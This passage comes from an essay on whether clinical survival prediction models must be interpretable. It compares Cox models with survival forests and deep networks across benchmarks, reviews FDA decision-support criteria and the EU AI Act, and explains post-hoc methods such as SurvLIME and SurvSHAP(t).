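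Bjerring and Busch accept that ordinary medicine is often opaque, but reply that opaque AI advice is in many cases different. Lithium illustrates one difference. A psychiatrist who cannot explain what the drug does in the brain can still explain the prescription by saying that the patient has bipolar disorder and that, in trials, people with that diagnosis relapsed less often on lithium than on a placebo. With an opaque prognosis, the doctor cannot explain how the advice follows from the facts about the patient. Patients can check whether they meet a trial's entry criteria, but they cannot see what they have in common with other people who received the same score.

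The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than defenders of black boxes sometimes notice. A drug trial tests whether the drug improves patients' health, whereas the validation studies described above test whether predictions match outcomes, which is closer to checking a thermometer's accuracy. The equivalent of a drug trial would randomly assign teams to work with or without the model, then compare how their patients fared. Thavanesan and colleagues and Haugg and colleagues both leave prospective trials to future work, so neither tool is ready for use by the standard that medicine applies to unexplained drugs.

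### Does reliability carry over to another hospital?

Drugs do not work equally well everywhere, since patients in ordinary clinics are often older and sicker than those in trials. But a tablet is the same in Oxford as in Southampton, and so is most of the body chemistry it acts on. A model instead relies on statistical patterns that partly depend on how each hospital chooses treatments and fills in its forms.

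Thavanesan and colleagues measured how well the oesophageal tool's models recognised each treatment using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a treatment to a patient who received it than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models for the main treatment decision transferred well, with average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.91 in Southampton and about 0.89 in Oxford. The models for palliative treatment did worse. The figures below are for XGBoost, the boosted tree method, which had the highest average at both hospitals.

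| Palliative treatment | AUC in Southampton | AUC in Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Best supportive care | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Stent alone | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Stent with chemotherapy or radiotherapy | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Predictions about stents worsened most, and survival after stenting also differed between the two hospitals. In Southampton, patients who received only a stent outlived those who received best supportive care, while in Oxford they did worse. The device is much the same in both cities, so the hospitals may have chosen different patients for it. A survival forest that takes treatment as an input learns from these choices as well as from the disease.

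Even a feature with the same name can mean different things at different hospitals. Southampton recorded 39 per cent of its patients as fully active, and Oxford 73 per cent. Thavanesan and colleagues suggest that Oxford's patients may have been fitter, that less fit patients may not have reached the team meeting, or that staff may have scored some patients wrongly. The forest treats a given score the same way whatever the cause. Its concordance still fell only slightly in Oxford, so a change of hospital does not always reduce performance much.

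Defenders of reliability can still rightly advise each hospital to test a model on its own patients, which doesn't require an explanation but is slow. Oxford needed more than a decade to collect the 475 palliative patients in the test, and treatments change over such a period. The tool already omits the immunotherapies that the UK has approved for metastatic disease since 2021, because too few patients in the data had received them.

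Knowing why a model makes its predictions could help a clinical team find problems sooner. If the team learned that the prognosis depended heavily on performance status, it could check how its own staff assign that score before using the model on any patient. Some problems can be found without an explanation. The list of inputs shows that the oesophageal tool takes no account of immunotherapy, and it would show the same omission in a deep network.

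Anyone who relies on test results also relies on the people who report them. Siddiqui and colleagues studied 721 children who were alive 100 days after a stem cell transplant. Their abstract reports a concordance index of 0.870 for one survival forest and 0.721 for a Cox model, but the paper's results table lists the same forest at 0.722. The forest has a better integrated Brier score than the Cox model in both places, so it may still have an advantage. By the table's figures, though, it ranks patients no better than the Cox model. A hospital that chose the forest after reading only the abstract would give up readable coefficients for an improvement in ranking that may not exist.

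## What do law and professional rules require to be explained?

A hospital that adopts a model because of its reported results depends on what others are required to disclose. Doctors must inform their patients, and software makers must inform regulators and the hospitals that use their products. A doctor may be able to inform a patient properly without knowing how a prediction tool works, and a maker can document a model thoroughly without explaining why it predicted a 35 per cent chance of surviving a year for a particular patient.

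### The doctor's duty to the patient

Consent law governs what doctors must tell patients before treatment. The British case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), for example, concerned what a patient must be told about risks and alternatives. A survival estimate is information about risk, so a duty to disclose risks plausibly covers it, but that duty is harder to extend to the calculation behind the estimate. A doctor who says that about 35 in 100 similar patients are alive after a year has described the risk, whether the figure comes from a Cox model or from a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

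The oesophageal cancer forest underestimates one-year survival when it predicts about 70 per cent. A doctor who knew this and passed on that figure without comment would be describing the risk badly. To describe it better, the doctor would need the test results that show this weakness, but not an explanation of the individual prediction.

### Escaping device regulation in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar by two FDA officials, list the four criteria that such software has to meet:

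1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

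Only Criterion 4 concerns opacity, but it does not require anyone to explain anything. If a product does not meet it, the FDA regulates that product as a device.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy Criterion 4 in other ways. Most of the recommendations concern the model as a whole. The FDA wants the maker to state the intended users and patients, list the inputs and their quality requirements, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested. The description should cover the general approach, the data and the validation results in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the data resemble their own patients. The FDA recommends providing this information even if the algorithm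 is complex or a trade secret.

The FDA recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected input values. It adds that knowing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps the doctor, for instance how it matched the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline.

In one example in the guidance, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its labelling states the purpose, the users and the patient population, and doctors have time to think. The FDA still treats it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose which inputs the software uses, doctors cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent, and nothing tells them about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".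 The agency weighs these three failings together, so the example does not show whether the last would be enough by itself to make the software a device.

### A survival forest under the FDA's criteria

If a company sold the oesophageal forest in the United States, the forest should meet Criteria 1 and 2 because its inputs, such as age, tumour stage and other illnesses, are ordinary medical information. Stage may depend on a scan, but a radiologist's written report also counts as medical information.

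Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts software that lists treatment options, ranked or not, but holds that software giving one specific output or directive does more than support a recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

The FDA's wording about an "option" is a poor guide here, because a survival probability is a single output and not really an option. The agency's examples are more useful. One is a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, using the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence. A health professional reviews the output, which supports planning and shared decision-making. The FDA places this program under enforcement discretion. A forest that predicts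 one-year survival from similar facts seems comparable, although one trained on a single hospital's unpublished records would fit the description less well.

The company could meet most of the recommendations for the remaining criterion, Criterion 4, without explaining any individual prediction. It could describe the method, the patients in Southampton and Oxford, and the test results, including how far ahead the predictions are well calibrated. It would have to replace the tool's default values with a warning about missing inputs.

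A survival curve alone would not show which variables mattered for the patient. Printing the forest's full trace would not help either, because the FDA asks makers to avoid information overload and to put the most decision-relevant information first. The company would probably need to summarize the main features behind each prediction, which a post-hoc explanation could do. The guidance does not specify how faithful to the model this summary must be.

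In one of the FDA's examples, software for patients with chronic lung disease satisfies Criterion 4 partly by comparing the patient's daily step count with those of people of similar age and disease severity in its database. A forest could also do something comparable by displaying the past patients who most often share a leaf with the new one. This would show the doctor which patients the model treats as similar, but not which features made them similar.

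The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not defined which decisions are time-critical. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care contexts. Choosing a cancer treatment is hardly an emergency, even if the team discusses it only briefly.

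### An image-based network under the same criteria

A deep survival network that reads pathology slides fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a medical image. The FDA's examples of devices include even software that only counts cells on digital slides. The network that predicts cancer survival from a photograph of the face would very likely fail as well. Faruq and Deoras define medical images to include any image acquired for a medical purpose, which would cover a photograph taken to estimate survival.

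Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so no explanation could bring image-based networks outside device regulation. The exemption gives their makers no incentive to explain predictions, even though these networks are among the hardest models to interpret. It does give an incentive to the makers of a forest that uses tabular clinical data. The table below applies the criteria to some invented products.

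| Product | Likely status | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Forest using age, stage and blood results, showing one-year survival and the main features behind it | Enforcement discretion | Resembles the lung transplant example |
| Same forest, showing only a survival curve | Probably a device | Doctor cannot see the key variables |
| Same forest with genetic variants added | Device | Sequence data count as a pattern |
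| Same forest, retrained to predict death within 24 hours | Device | Too little time for review |
| Same forest, sold to patients | Device | Users are not health professionals |
| Network reading slides or face photographs | Device | Analyses an image |

### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These duties include transparency and human oversight requirements, which fall mostly on the provider, the company that makes the system. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer and has its own duties.

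A system can be high-risk under the Act through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, or Annex I, which lists product laws, including the EU's regulation on medical devices. Under Annex I, software is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A prognostic tool that is a medical device would normally qualify under Annex I. The test concerns the product and its assessment, so a maker cannot avoid it merely by saying that a doctor makes the final decision.

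None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027.

The European Union justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Companies therefore have no finished standard that specifies how transparent a survival network has to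 be.

Two other changes could matter more to patients than the delay. Models on the market before the new date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a survival network in July 2028 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting those rules. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

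The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission may limit the articles on transparency and human oversight, among others. The Act no longer regulates machinery directly, but it still regulates medical devices directly. The rules on what makers of prognostic software must disclose in 2028 are therefore partly undecided. Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU has only gained time.

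Hospitals that use AI systems in the European Union must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, taking account of the staff's training and the patients concerned. The EU softened this duty in 2026 and made explicit that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A hospital could meet the duty with a course on what calibration means, which would be useful but would not explain any patient's result.

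### Rights concerning an individual decision

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the Omnibus left unchanged, also provides a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so a patient could not invoke it if their doctor used a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right could apply if the device also fell within one of the uses listed in Annex III.

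Data-protection law gives people in the EU a separate right to information about automated decisions, on which the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 in case C-203/22. This right is hard to apply to a tool that only advises a doctor. The decision looks like the oncologist's if they weigh a predicted survival curve against the patient's fitness and wishes, but it looks much more automated if a clinic refuses surgery to everyone below a set score, even if a doctor signs the form.

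### A reason for one patient or documentation of the model

The rules described here do not always require survival models to be interpretable, so Murris (2024) overstates the case in *Tree-Based Approaches for Interpretable Modeling in Healthcare* by calling better interpretability essential to meet regulatory requirements in healthcare. In the United States, showing a doctor the reasons for a prediction can help a maker stay outside device regulation, but Criterion 4 does not bar a maker from selling an unexplained model as a device. In the EU, the AI Act's right to an explanation does not cover a prognostic tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, and it is doubtful that the data-protection right applies to a tool that only advises.

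Most of the other requirements call for documentation. These include the FDA's recommendations on intended use, data and validation, and TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for researchers who publish prediction models. TRIPOD+AI covers the published model, so a paper that followed it closely would still not explain a later patient's result. Documentation does let a hospital compare its patients with those in the study, and careful reporting makes it easier to catch discrepancies, such as the two concordance figures for one forest in the transplant study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

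A rule requiring a reason for every prediction would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. Murris notes that there is no standardised method for measuring interpretability. The FDA suggests only that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation.

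## Do the opaque models predict better?

On ordinary tables of clinical features, opaque models have shown little or no overall advantage over readable ones. The results are less settled for images and very large datasets. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers run many methods on the same datasets. If opaque models did predict much better, as the "lethal prejudice" argument assumes, a rule that pushed hospitals towards readable models would harm patients.

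### A neutral comparison on 34 datasets

*A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data* (Burk, Zobolas and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test on ordinary tables. It compares 21 models on 34 public datasets, each with at least 100 events and fewer features than records. The comparison is neutral in that the team was not introducing a new method. The team includes an author of one of the forest programs, and it contacted the developers of every method to discuss the settings.

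Most machine-learning models have settings that someone must choose, such as the minimum size of a leaf. Trying many settings and reporting the best result overstates accuracy, because some settings do well by luck. Burk and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation. They set aside a third of the records, chose the settings by further splitting the other two thirds, and then measured accuracy on the third they had set aside. They did this for each third in turn, and repeated the procedure ten times on datasets with fewer than 500 events. For each model, they tried up to about 50 combinations per setting, or about 300 for an oblique forest with six settings. They ran the whole process twice, choosing settings once for concordance and once for the integrated Brier score.

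No model significantly outperformed the Cox model on either measure. The models with the best average ranks for concordance were a boosted accelerated-failure-time model, an ordinary accelerated-failure-time regression, an additive Cox model (which lets each feature have a curved effect) and CoxBoost. Only oblique random survival forests and CoxBoost ranked above the Cox model on the integrated Brier score. XGBoost with the Cox formula ranked significantly below the Cox model, partly because the program often failed to finish.

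Several of these leading models are not opaque. CoxBoost, a form of likelihood-based boosting, builds up the coefficients of a Cox model in small steps, so its output is still a weighted sum of features. The ordinary accelerated-failure-time regression also has one coefficient per feature. Of the two models that beat Cox on the Brier score, only the oblique forest is opaque.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models are equally good, because a test that compares average ranks and corrects for many comparisons could miss a modest advantage. The Cox model also rarely came first on any one dataset. Burk and colleagues therefore looked at subgroups of datasets. Where a standard test found that the Cox model's assumptions failed, Cox lost its lead, and conditional inference forests and oblique forests had the best Brier scores. More flexible boosting methods also ranked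 higher on datasets with at least 1,000 records, while Cox and CoxBoost led on smaller ones. These two findings overlap, because failed assumptions are easier to detect in large datasets.

Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) called the Cox model "sufficient for most practitioners" in an earlier preprint version, which included 19 models. In the published paper, they instead recommend starting with Cox or CoxBoost and considering other methods when there is evidence that the Cox assumptions fail.

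The benchmark leaves out several cases where opaque models might do best. It does not include deep networks, because the researchers could not run them reliably in their software, and it does not cover competing risks, features that change over time or datasets with more features than records. It may also understate how well forests predict on large datasets. When a program ran out of time or memory, the researchers gave it the score of a Kaplan-Meier curve, which ignores every feature. In the preprint, all four forest programs failed in this way on a dataset of 26,574 people.

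### Which model is better calibrated?

Burk and colleagues also measured calibration in two ways, with partly conflicting results. D-calibration checks whether patients' predicted survival probabilities at their times of death are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is right. In the preprint, the standard and oblique forests were among the best on this test, while the conditional inference forest and the Cox model were among the worst. Van Houwelingen's α compares predicted with observed hazards and should be close to 1. The standard and oblique forests did poorly on this measure, while two penalised Cox models, which shrink their coefficients towards zero, did well.

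The Nelson-Aalen estimator did well on both, although it gives every patient the same curve. Good calibration is therefore not enough to make a model useful for individuals. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the D-calibration test also becomes easier to pass as censoring increases. DeepHit failed it in 33.8 per cent of cases on datasets with at most 40 per cent censoring, but in 13.3 per cent on datasets with at least 80 per cent. The failure rate of a penalised Cox model fell from 24.6 per cent to zero.

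### When concordance misleads

Which model predicts better can depend on the measure used. *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2025) compares the two methods on data from two clinical trials, one in a liver disease and one in advanced prostate cancer. The table gives the estimates for the Cox model and a forest with log-rank splitting, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

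| Trial | Measure | Cox model | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease, 312 patients | Concordance | 0.776 (0.735 to 0.817) | 0.855 (0.778 to 0.932) |
| Liver disease, 312 patients | Integrated Brier score | 0.131 (0.124 to 0.161) | 0.116 (0.106 to 0.146) |
| Prostate cancer, 474 patients | Concordance | 0.521 (0.513 to 0.530) | 0.660 (0.438 to 0.881) |
| Prostate cancer, 474 patients | Integrated Brier score | 0.201 (0.194 to 0.211) | 0.170 (0.158 to 0.199) |

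The forest looks better in every row, but the intervals overlap. The estimates are also based partly on accuracy in the patients used to train the model, which may overstate the forest's accuracy because a forest fits its training data closely.

Graf and colleagues then simulated patients resembling those in each trial. They trained both models on 100, 200 or 400 patients and tested them on 500 new ones, repeating this 500 times for each scenario. The forest nearly always had the higher concordance. But the Cox model had a clearly better integrated Brier score in the simulations based on the liver trial when hazards were not proportional, which is where forests are supposed to have the advantage. The treatment's effect was the only one that changed over time in those scenarios, so the Cox model was wrong about just that feature.

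Calibration explains part of the disagreement. The forest's predictions covered too narrow a range. For example, if one patient's true chance of survival is 0.90 and another's is 0.20, a forest might predict 0.80 and 0.35, which ranks the patients correctly but gives both the wrong probability. Graf and colleagues caution that their calibration curves used a Cox regression to estimate the true outcomes, which could have favoured the Cox model.

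The forest's advantage on the Brier score was largest in small samples, whereas Burk and colleagues found that flexible methods did better in large ones. The two results cover different ranges of sample size. With 100 patients and 60 per cent censoring, only about 40 deaths are available to estimate the effects of a dozen or more features, far fewer than the customary ten per feature. A Cox model without a penalty is unstable with so few deaths, but much of the problem is gone by 400 patients.

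A hospital can also measure how much a flexible model adds on its own data. *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability* (Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl, 2025) presents survcompare, a software package that uses repeated nested cross-validation to compare a Cox model, a flexible model (a survival forest or DeepHit) and a combination of the two. If the combination predicts no better than the Cox model alone, the flexible model has captured little that the Cox model missed. In simulated data with nonlinear effects or interactions, machine learning predicted better than the Cox model with about 500 or more patients. On real tabular clinical data, the gains were minimal, and a penalised Cox model sometimes achieved much of the same improvement.

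### Gene expression

Genetic datasets often include few patients, which may offset any advantage deep networks gain from learning interactions among thousands of genes that no analyst could specify by hand. One dataset in Dening and colleagues' benchmark has 15,500 features and 123 patients. An ordinary Cox model can't be fitted reliably when features outnumber patients, so the fair comparison for a deep network is a penalised Cox model.

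*SurvBoard* (Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve methods, ten of which used deep learning, on 28 cancer datasets that combined clinical features with gene activity and other molecular measurements. BlockForest, an opaque survival forest that samples clinical and molecular features separately, performed best overall. A penalised linear model, which is readable, came a close second, ahead of the deep networks. One deep network had the best average rank for concordance but was among the worst for the Brier score and calibration.

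Dening and colleagues found a similar weakness across 49 datasets. The integrated Brier scores of three of the five deep networks worsened by 0.02 to 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of features. Forests and penalised Cox models remained reliable.

Molecular data may add little to the predictive power of clinical features. Wissel and colleagues cite a 2020 benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues on 18 cancers, in which even the best models using several kinds of molecular data did not significantly outperform one that used only clinical features.

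### Images and repeated scans

A Cox model cannot take pixels as input, so the practical alternative to an image network is a Cox model that uses clinical features or measurements from the image. Shamsutdinova and colleagues found machine learning ahead on imaging data. *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (2025), a systematic review, lists a random forest that combined slide and molecular features and reached an area under the curve of 0.929 for five-year survival. But its developers had only 216 patients and tested it only by cross-validation, so the figure may not hold in another hospital.

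If an image does contain extra information, a network may be needed to extract it, but a Cox model can then predict survival using the network's output as one more feature. The clinician could see how much the image contributed to the hazard, but not what in the image the network had responded to.

When software turned brain scans into named measurements, a Cox model predicted Alzheimer's disease slightly better than two deep networks. *Predicting MCI-to-Alzheimer's Conversion* (Arias Santa, Daza-Santacoloma and Serna Serna, 2026) reports on 661 people with mild cognitive impairment who were followed over time, 250 of whom developed Alzheimer's disease. The models used six clinical features and 18 features from repeated scans (the average volume, variability and rate of shrinkage of six brain regions). The Cox model had a concordance index of 0.863, and the lowest of the seven models tested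 had 0.853.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would forecast. The researchers used every scan up to diagnosis or the last visit, so the summaries can reflect how long a person was followed. Because the models shared this signal, it may also have made their scores more similar. In a separate group of 78 people, DeepSurv's concordance fell to 0.551, compared with about 0.76 for a forest and a simple parametric regression. That group had roughly one event per feature, so the result is only weak evidence that deep networks are less stable in small samples. Kim and colleagues' comparison on repeated measurements, described earlier, also found no advantage for deep models.

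### Very large datasets

Dening and colleagues give the best recent evidence that deep networks can predict better than other methods. They compared ten methods, including five deep networks, on datasets of 26 to 100,000 records. When they chose settings by the integrated Brier score, DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and first on larger ones. DeepSurv and XGBoost also consistently outperformed Cox models on the large datasets.

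Only nine of the 49 datasets have 5,000 records or more, and three of those concern hard drives, music subscriptions and online loans. The gain can also be small. On the hard-drive data, with about 52,000 records, a penalised Cox model took 7 minutes and improved on a boosted tree model's concordance index by 6.4 per cent, while DeepSurv took 2.25 hours and improved on it by 7.4 per cent. Dening and colleagues describe a financial benchmark by Green and colleagues in which deep networks did particularly badly even with more than 200,000 records per task, apparently because they were hard to tune.

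Across all 49 datasets, differences between the datasets accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in concordance. The choice of model, the measure used for tuning and recorded dataset characteristics such as size together accounted for 23 per cent. Better data may therefore matter more than a more complex model for ranking patients. The model mattered more for the Brier score and calibration, and earlier studies may have understated how well the opaque models perform on these measures. Tuning by the Brier score instead of concordance improved XGBoost's integrated Brier score by 0.083 and that of SurvTRACE, a deep network, by 0.068, with almost no loss of concordance.

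Dening and colleagues conclude that the Cox model owes its good reputation to narrow evaluation, but they still recommend a penalised Cox model as the default for small and medium datasets.

### Why so many papers report a win for machine learning

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it predicts better than existing ones. In *TabSurv*, Kirpichenko, Konstantinov and Utkin (2026) report that their networks beat forests and older deep networks on average across ten datasets. *CoFormerSurv*, which presents another deep method, reports that DeepSurv's concordance on gene expression was 0.643, 8.8 per cent better than a random survival forest's. Wissel and colleagues, however, found that on gene expression alone, forests and penalised regression predicted better than deep networks, especially when there were few events.

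This pattern can arise without dishonesty, because researchers know their own method best and tend to spend more effort on it than on the baseline. For example, *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) used a fixed penalty for the Cox model instead of an automated search for the best one. An analyst who wanted the Cox model to do well would tune the penalty and perhaps add curved terms.

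Small test sets make chance differences look like progress. Dening and colleagues trained DeepSurv on 295 patients with 4,912 features and varied only the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random. Concordance was 0.728 with no dropout, 0.689 at a rate of 0.35 and 0.744 at 0.5, with no steady trend. The standard deviation across the five test sets was 0.03 to 0.06. A researcher who reported the best of these settings on a single split could claim an improvement of several points that would disappear on new patients. Wissel and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed when they just repeated the random splits.

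Researchers can also choose a measure that suits their model. On a large breast cancer dataset, the penalised linear model in Wissel and colleagues' study had the best Brier score and calibration but one of the worst concordance indices. It would have ranked near the bottom in a paper that reported only concordance.

Wissel and colleagues warn that treatment variables can partly reveal the outcome. In their example, doctors may withhold radiotherapy from patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, if they expect them to die soon, so a model trained on data about who received it partly learns the doctors' own prognosis. This can inflate the accuracy of any model, including Cox, and makes a paper's reported accuracy a poor guide to how the model would perform before treatment is chosen.

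### When accuracy is a reason to accept opacity

The accuracy argument for opaque models is strongest when a dataset has many thousands of records, or when the useful information is in images that nobody knows how to turn into measurements. It can also apply to smaller tables if risk depends on curves or interactions that the analyst has not put into the Cox model. The analyst may get some of that gain without an opaque model, since the additive Cox model did well in Burk and colleagues' comparison.

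For a typical clinical dataset of a few hundred patients, the argument that opaque models predict better is weak. A hospital would need to see the opaque model beat a well-tuned Cox model on the hospital's own patients, in both calibration and concordance. It would also need to know whether the difference would change any decisions. Raising concordance by 0.01 means correctly ordering one more pair of patients out of every hundred pairs, and both patients in that pair might receive the same treatment anyway.

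## Can an explanation be computed after the model is trained?

A hospital that finds an opaque model more accurate on its own patients can keep the model and then try to work out how it makes its predictions. A program can compute such a post-hoc explanation by running the trained model many times on altered inputs, or by examining the model's weights, and summarising the results. Some methods describe the whole model, which suits a developer or a regulator, while others describe one patient's prediction, which is usually what a clinician wants.

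Much of the software is free. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) present *survex*, an R package that works with any model that outputs a survival function or a cumulative hazard. The user chooses whether to explain the survival function, the cumulative hazard or a single risk score, and this choice can change the explanation.

### What the whole model relies on

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The program shuffles the feature's values among the patients, so that each patient gets, for example, someone else's lymph node status, and measures accuracy again. Measuring accuracy with the Brier score at successive times shows whether the feature matters more for early or late predictions. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, applied this to a forest trained on 299 patients with heart failure. Shuffling the ejection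 fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) worsened the integrated Brier score by 0.0456, and shuffling creatinine did so by 0.0454.

These figures don't show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk. They can also understate a feature's importance. If two features carry the same information, shuffling either one may barely reduce the model's accuracy because it can still use the other.

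An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows whether changing a feature raises or lowers one patient's prediction. The program varies that feature, keeps the rest fixed and plots the prediction at each value. In the invented Cox model, changing the 74-year-old's lymph nodes from positive to clear raises predicted five-year survival from 0.51 to 0.72. A partial dependence curve is the average of these curves over many patients.

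Averaging can hide differences between patients. In the one-unit network described earlier, positive nodes triple the hazard of patients over 70 but don't change the hazard of younger ones. With a reference survival of 0.80, positive nodes would lower five-year survival to 0.51 in the older group and leave it at 0.80 in the younger. If the groups are equally large, the partial dependence curve falls from 0.80 to 0.66, which doesn't match the change in either group.

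Both kinds of curve can reveal effects that change over time. In the simulation by Langbein and colleagues described earlier, a treatment helped at first and caused harm later. The forest's partial dependence curves for treated and untreated patients crossed within the first three years, while the Cox model's could not cross. Yet the two models had similar Brier scores, so someone comparing only the scores could have chosen the Cox model and missed the reversal.

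Partial dependence is less reliable when features are correlated. In another simulation in the same review, two strongly correlated features had equally large but opposite effects on the hazard, yet a forest's partial dependence curves were nearly flat, with average survival changing by less than 0.2. The program drew the curves by combining high values of one feature with low values of the other, and the training data contained few such patients.

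Accumulated local effects avoid most of these unrealistic combinations. For example, for patients whose blood marker is between 40 and 50, the program compares predictions at 50 with predictions at 40 and averages the differences. It repeats this for each range and adds up the results. In the simulation, this method recovered both strong effects.

### Fitting a Cox model around one patient

SurvLIME extends LIME, the method in the oesophageal cancer tool, to survival curves. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, use a Cox model to imitate the black box near one patient. The program proceeds as follows:

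1. It generates many artificial patients (1,000 in their experiments) by slightly changing the real patient's features.
2. It runs the black box on each of them to get a cumulative hazard curve.
3. It gives more weight to artificial patients who are closer to the real one.
4. It finds the Cox coefficients b that best reproduce the curves.

Apart from a correction for working with logarithms, the coefficients minimise

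Σ w_k · Σ (ln H_j(x_k) − ln H0_j − b·x_k)² · (t_{j+1} − t_j)

Here w_k is the weight of artificial patient k, H_j is the black box's cumulative hazard in time interval j, and H0_j is a baseline estimated from the training data. The result is a short list of coefficients like an ordinary Cox model's, but they apply only to patients similar to the one being explained.

Kovalev and colleagues tested SurvLIME on simulated data with known true coefficients. When the black box was itself a Cox model, SurvLIME recovered its coefficients closely. In one test, they trained the Cox model on a mixture of two groups with different true coefficients. SurvLIME returned the coefficients of the fitted model, which matched neither group. This is how it should behave, but it means that if a model represents the disease poorly, a faithful explanation of that model will too.

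The same paper describes forests trained on only 10 to 40 cases, for which the explanations changed greatly from one training set to the next. The paper attributes this to the forests, whose predictions also changed.

Langbein and colleagues object in their 2024 review that the simulations used only data that followed a Cox model and so mainly showed that the fitting procedure works. They also criticise the unexplained choice of weights, since different weights can give different coefficients. SurvLIME also returns only a single number, even for a feature whose effect reverses over time, as with the kidney transplants discussed earlier.

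In *SurvBeX*, Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov (2023) point out that hazards may not be proportional even among very similar patients. They replace the Cox model with an estimator that predicts a patient's survival from past patients, giving more weight to similar ones. The coefficients control how much each feature counts towards similarity. But the formula squares them, so their signs have no meaning and they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

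### Sharing a prediction among the features

In the invented cancer model, age and positive nodes together lower five-year survival from 0.80 to 0.51, but age's share of the drop depends on whether it is counted first or second. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, resolves this by averaging age's share over every possible order.

Krzyziński and colleagues apply this at each point in time, in the method they call SurvSHAP(t). For feature d and time t, the Shapley value is

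φ_t(d) = (1/p!) · Σ [ e_t(before d, and d) − e_t(before d) ]

The sum runs over all p! orders of the p features, and "before d" means the features that come before d in that order. e_t(D) is the average predicted survival at time t when the features in D have the patient's values and the others have values from a reference group. For now, that group is the single reference patient.

| Order | Five-year survival, per cent | Age, points | Nodes, points |
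|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then nodes | 80.0 → 71.6 → 51.2 | −8.4 | −20.4 |
| Nodes, then age | 80.0 → 64.0 → 51.2 | −12.8 | −16.0 |
| Average | | −10.6 | −18.2 |

Age therefore receives about 11 points and nodes about 18, which add up to the full difference of 29. The calculation uses only four predictions, so it would work the same way if they came from a forest or a network.

These shares depend on the reference group, so changing the group changes a patient's explanation even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

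| Reference group | Its average survival, per cent | Age, points | Nodes, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or younger, clear nodes | 80.0 | −10.6 | −18.2 |
| Equal numbers of all four combinations | 66.7 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Over 70, clear nodes | 71.6 | 0 | −20.4 |

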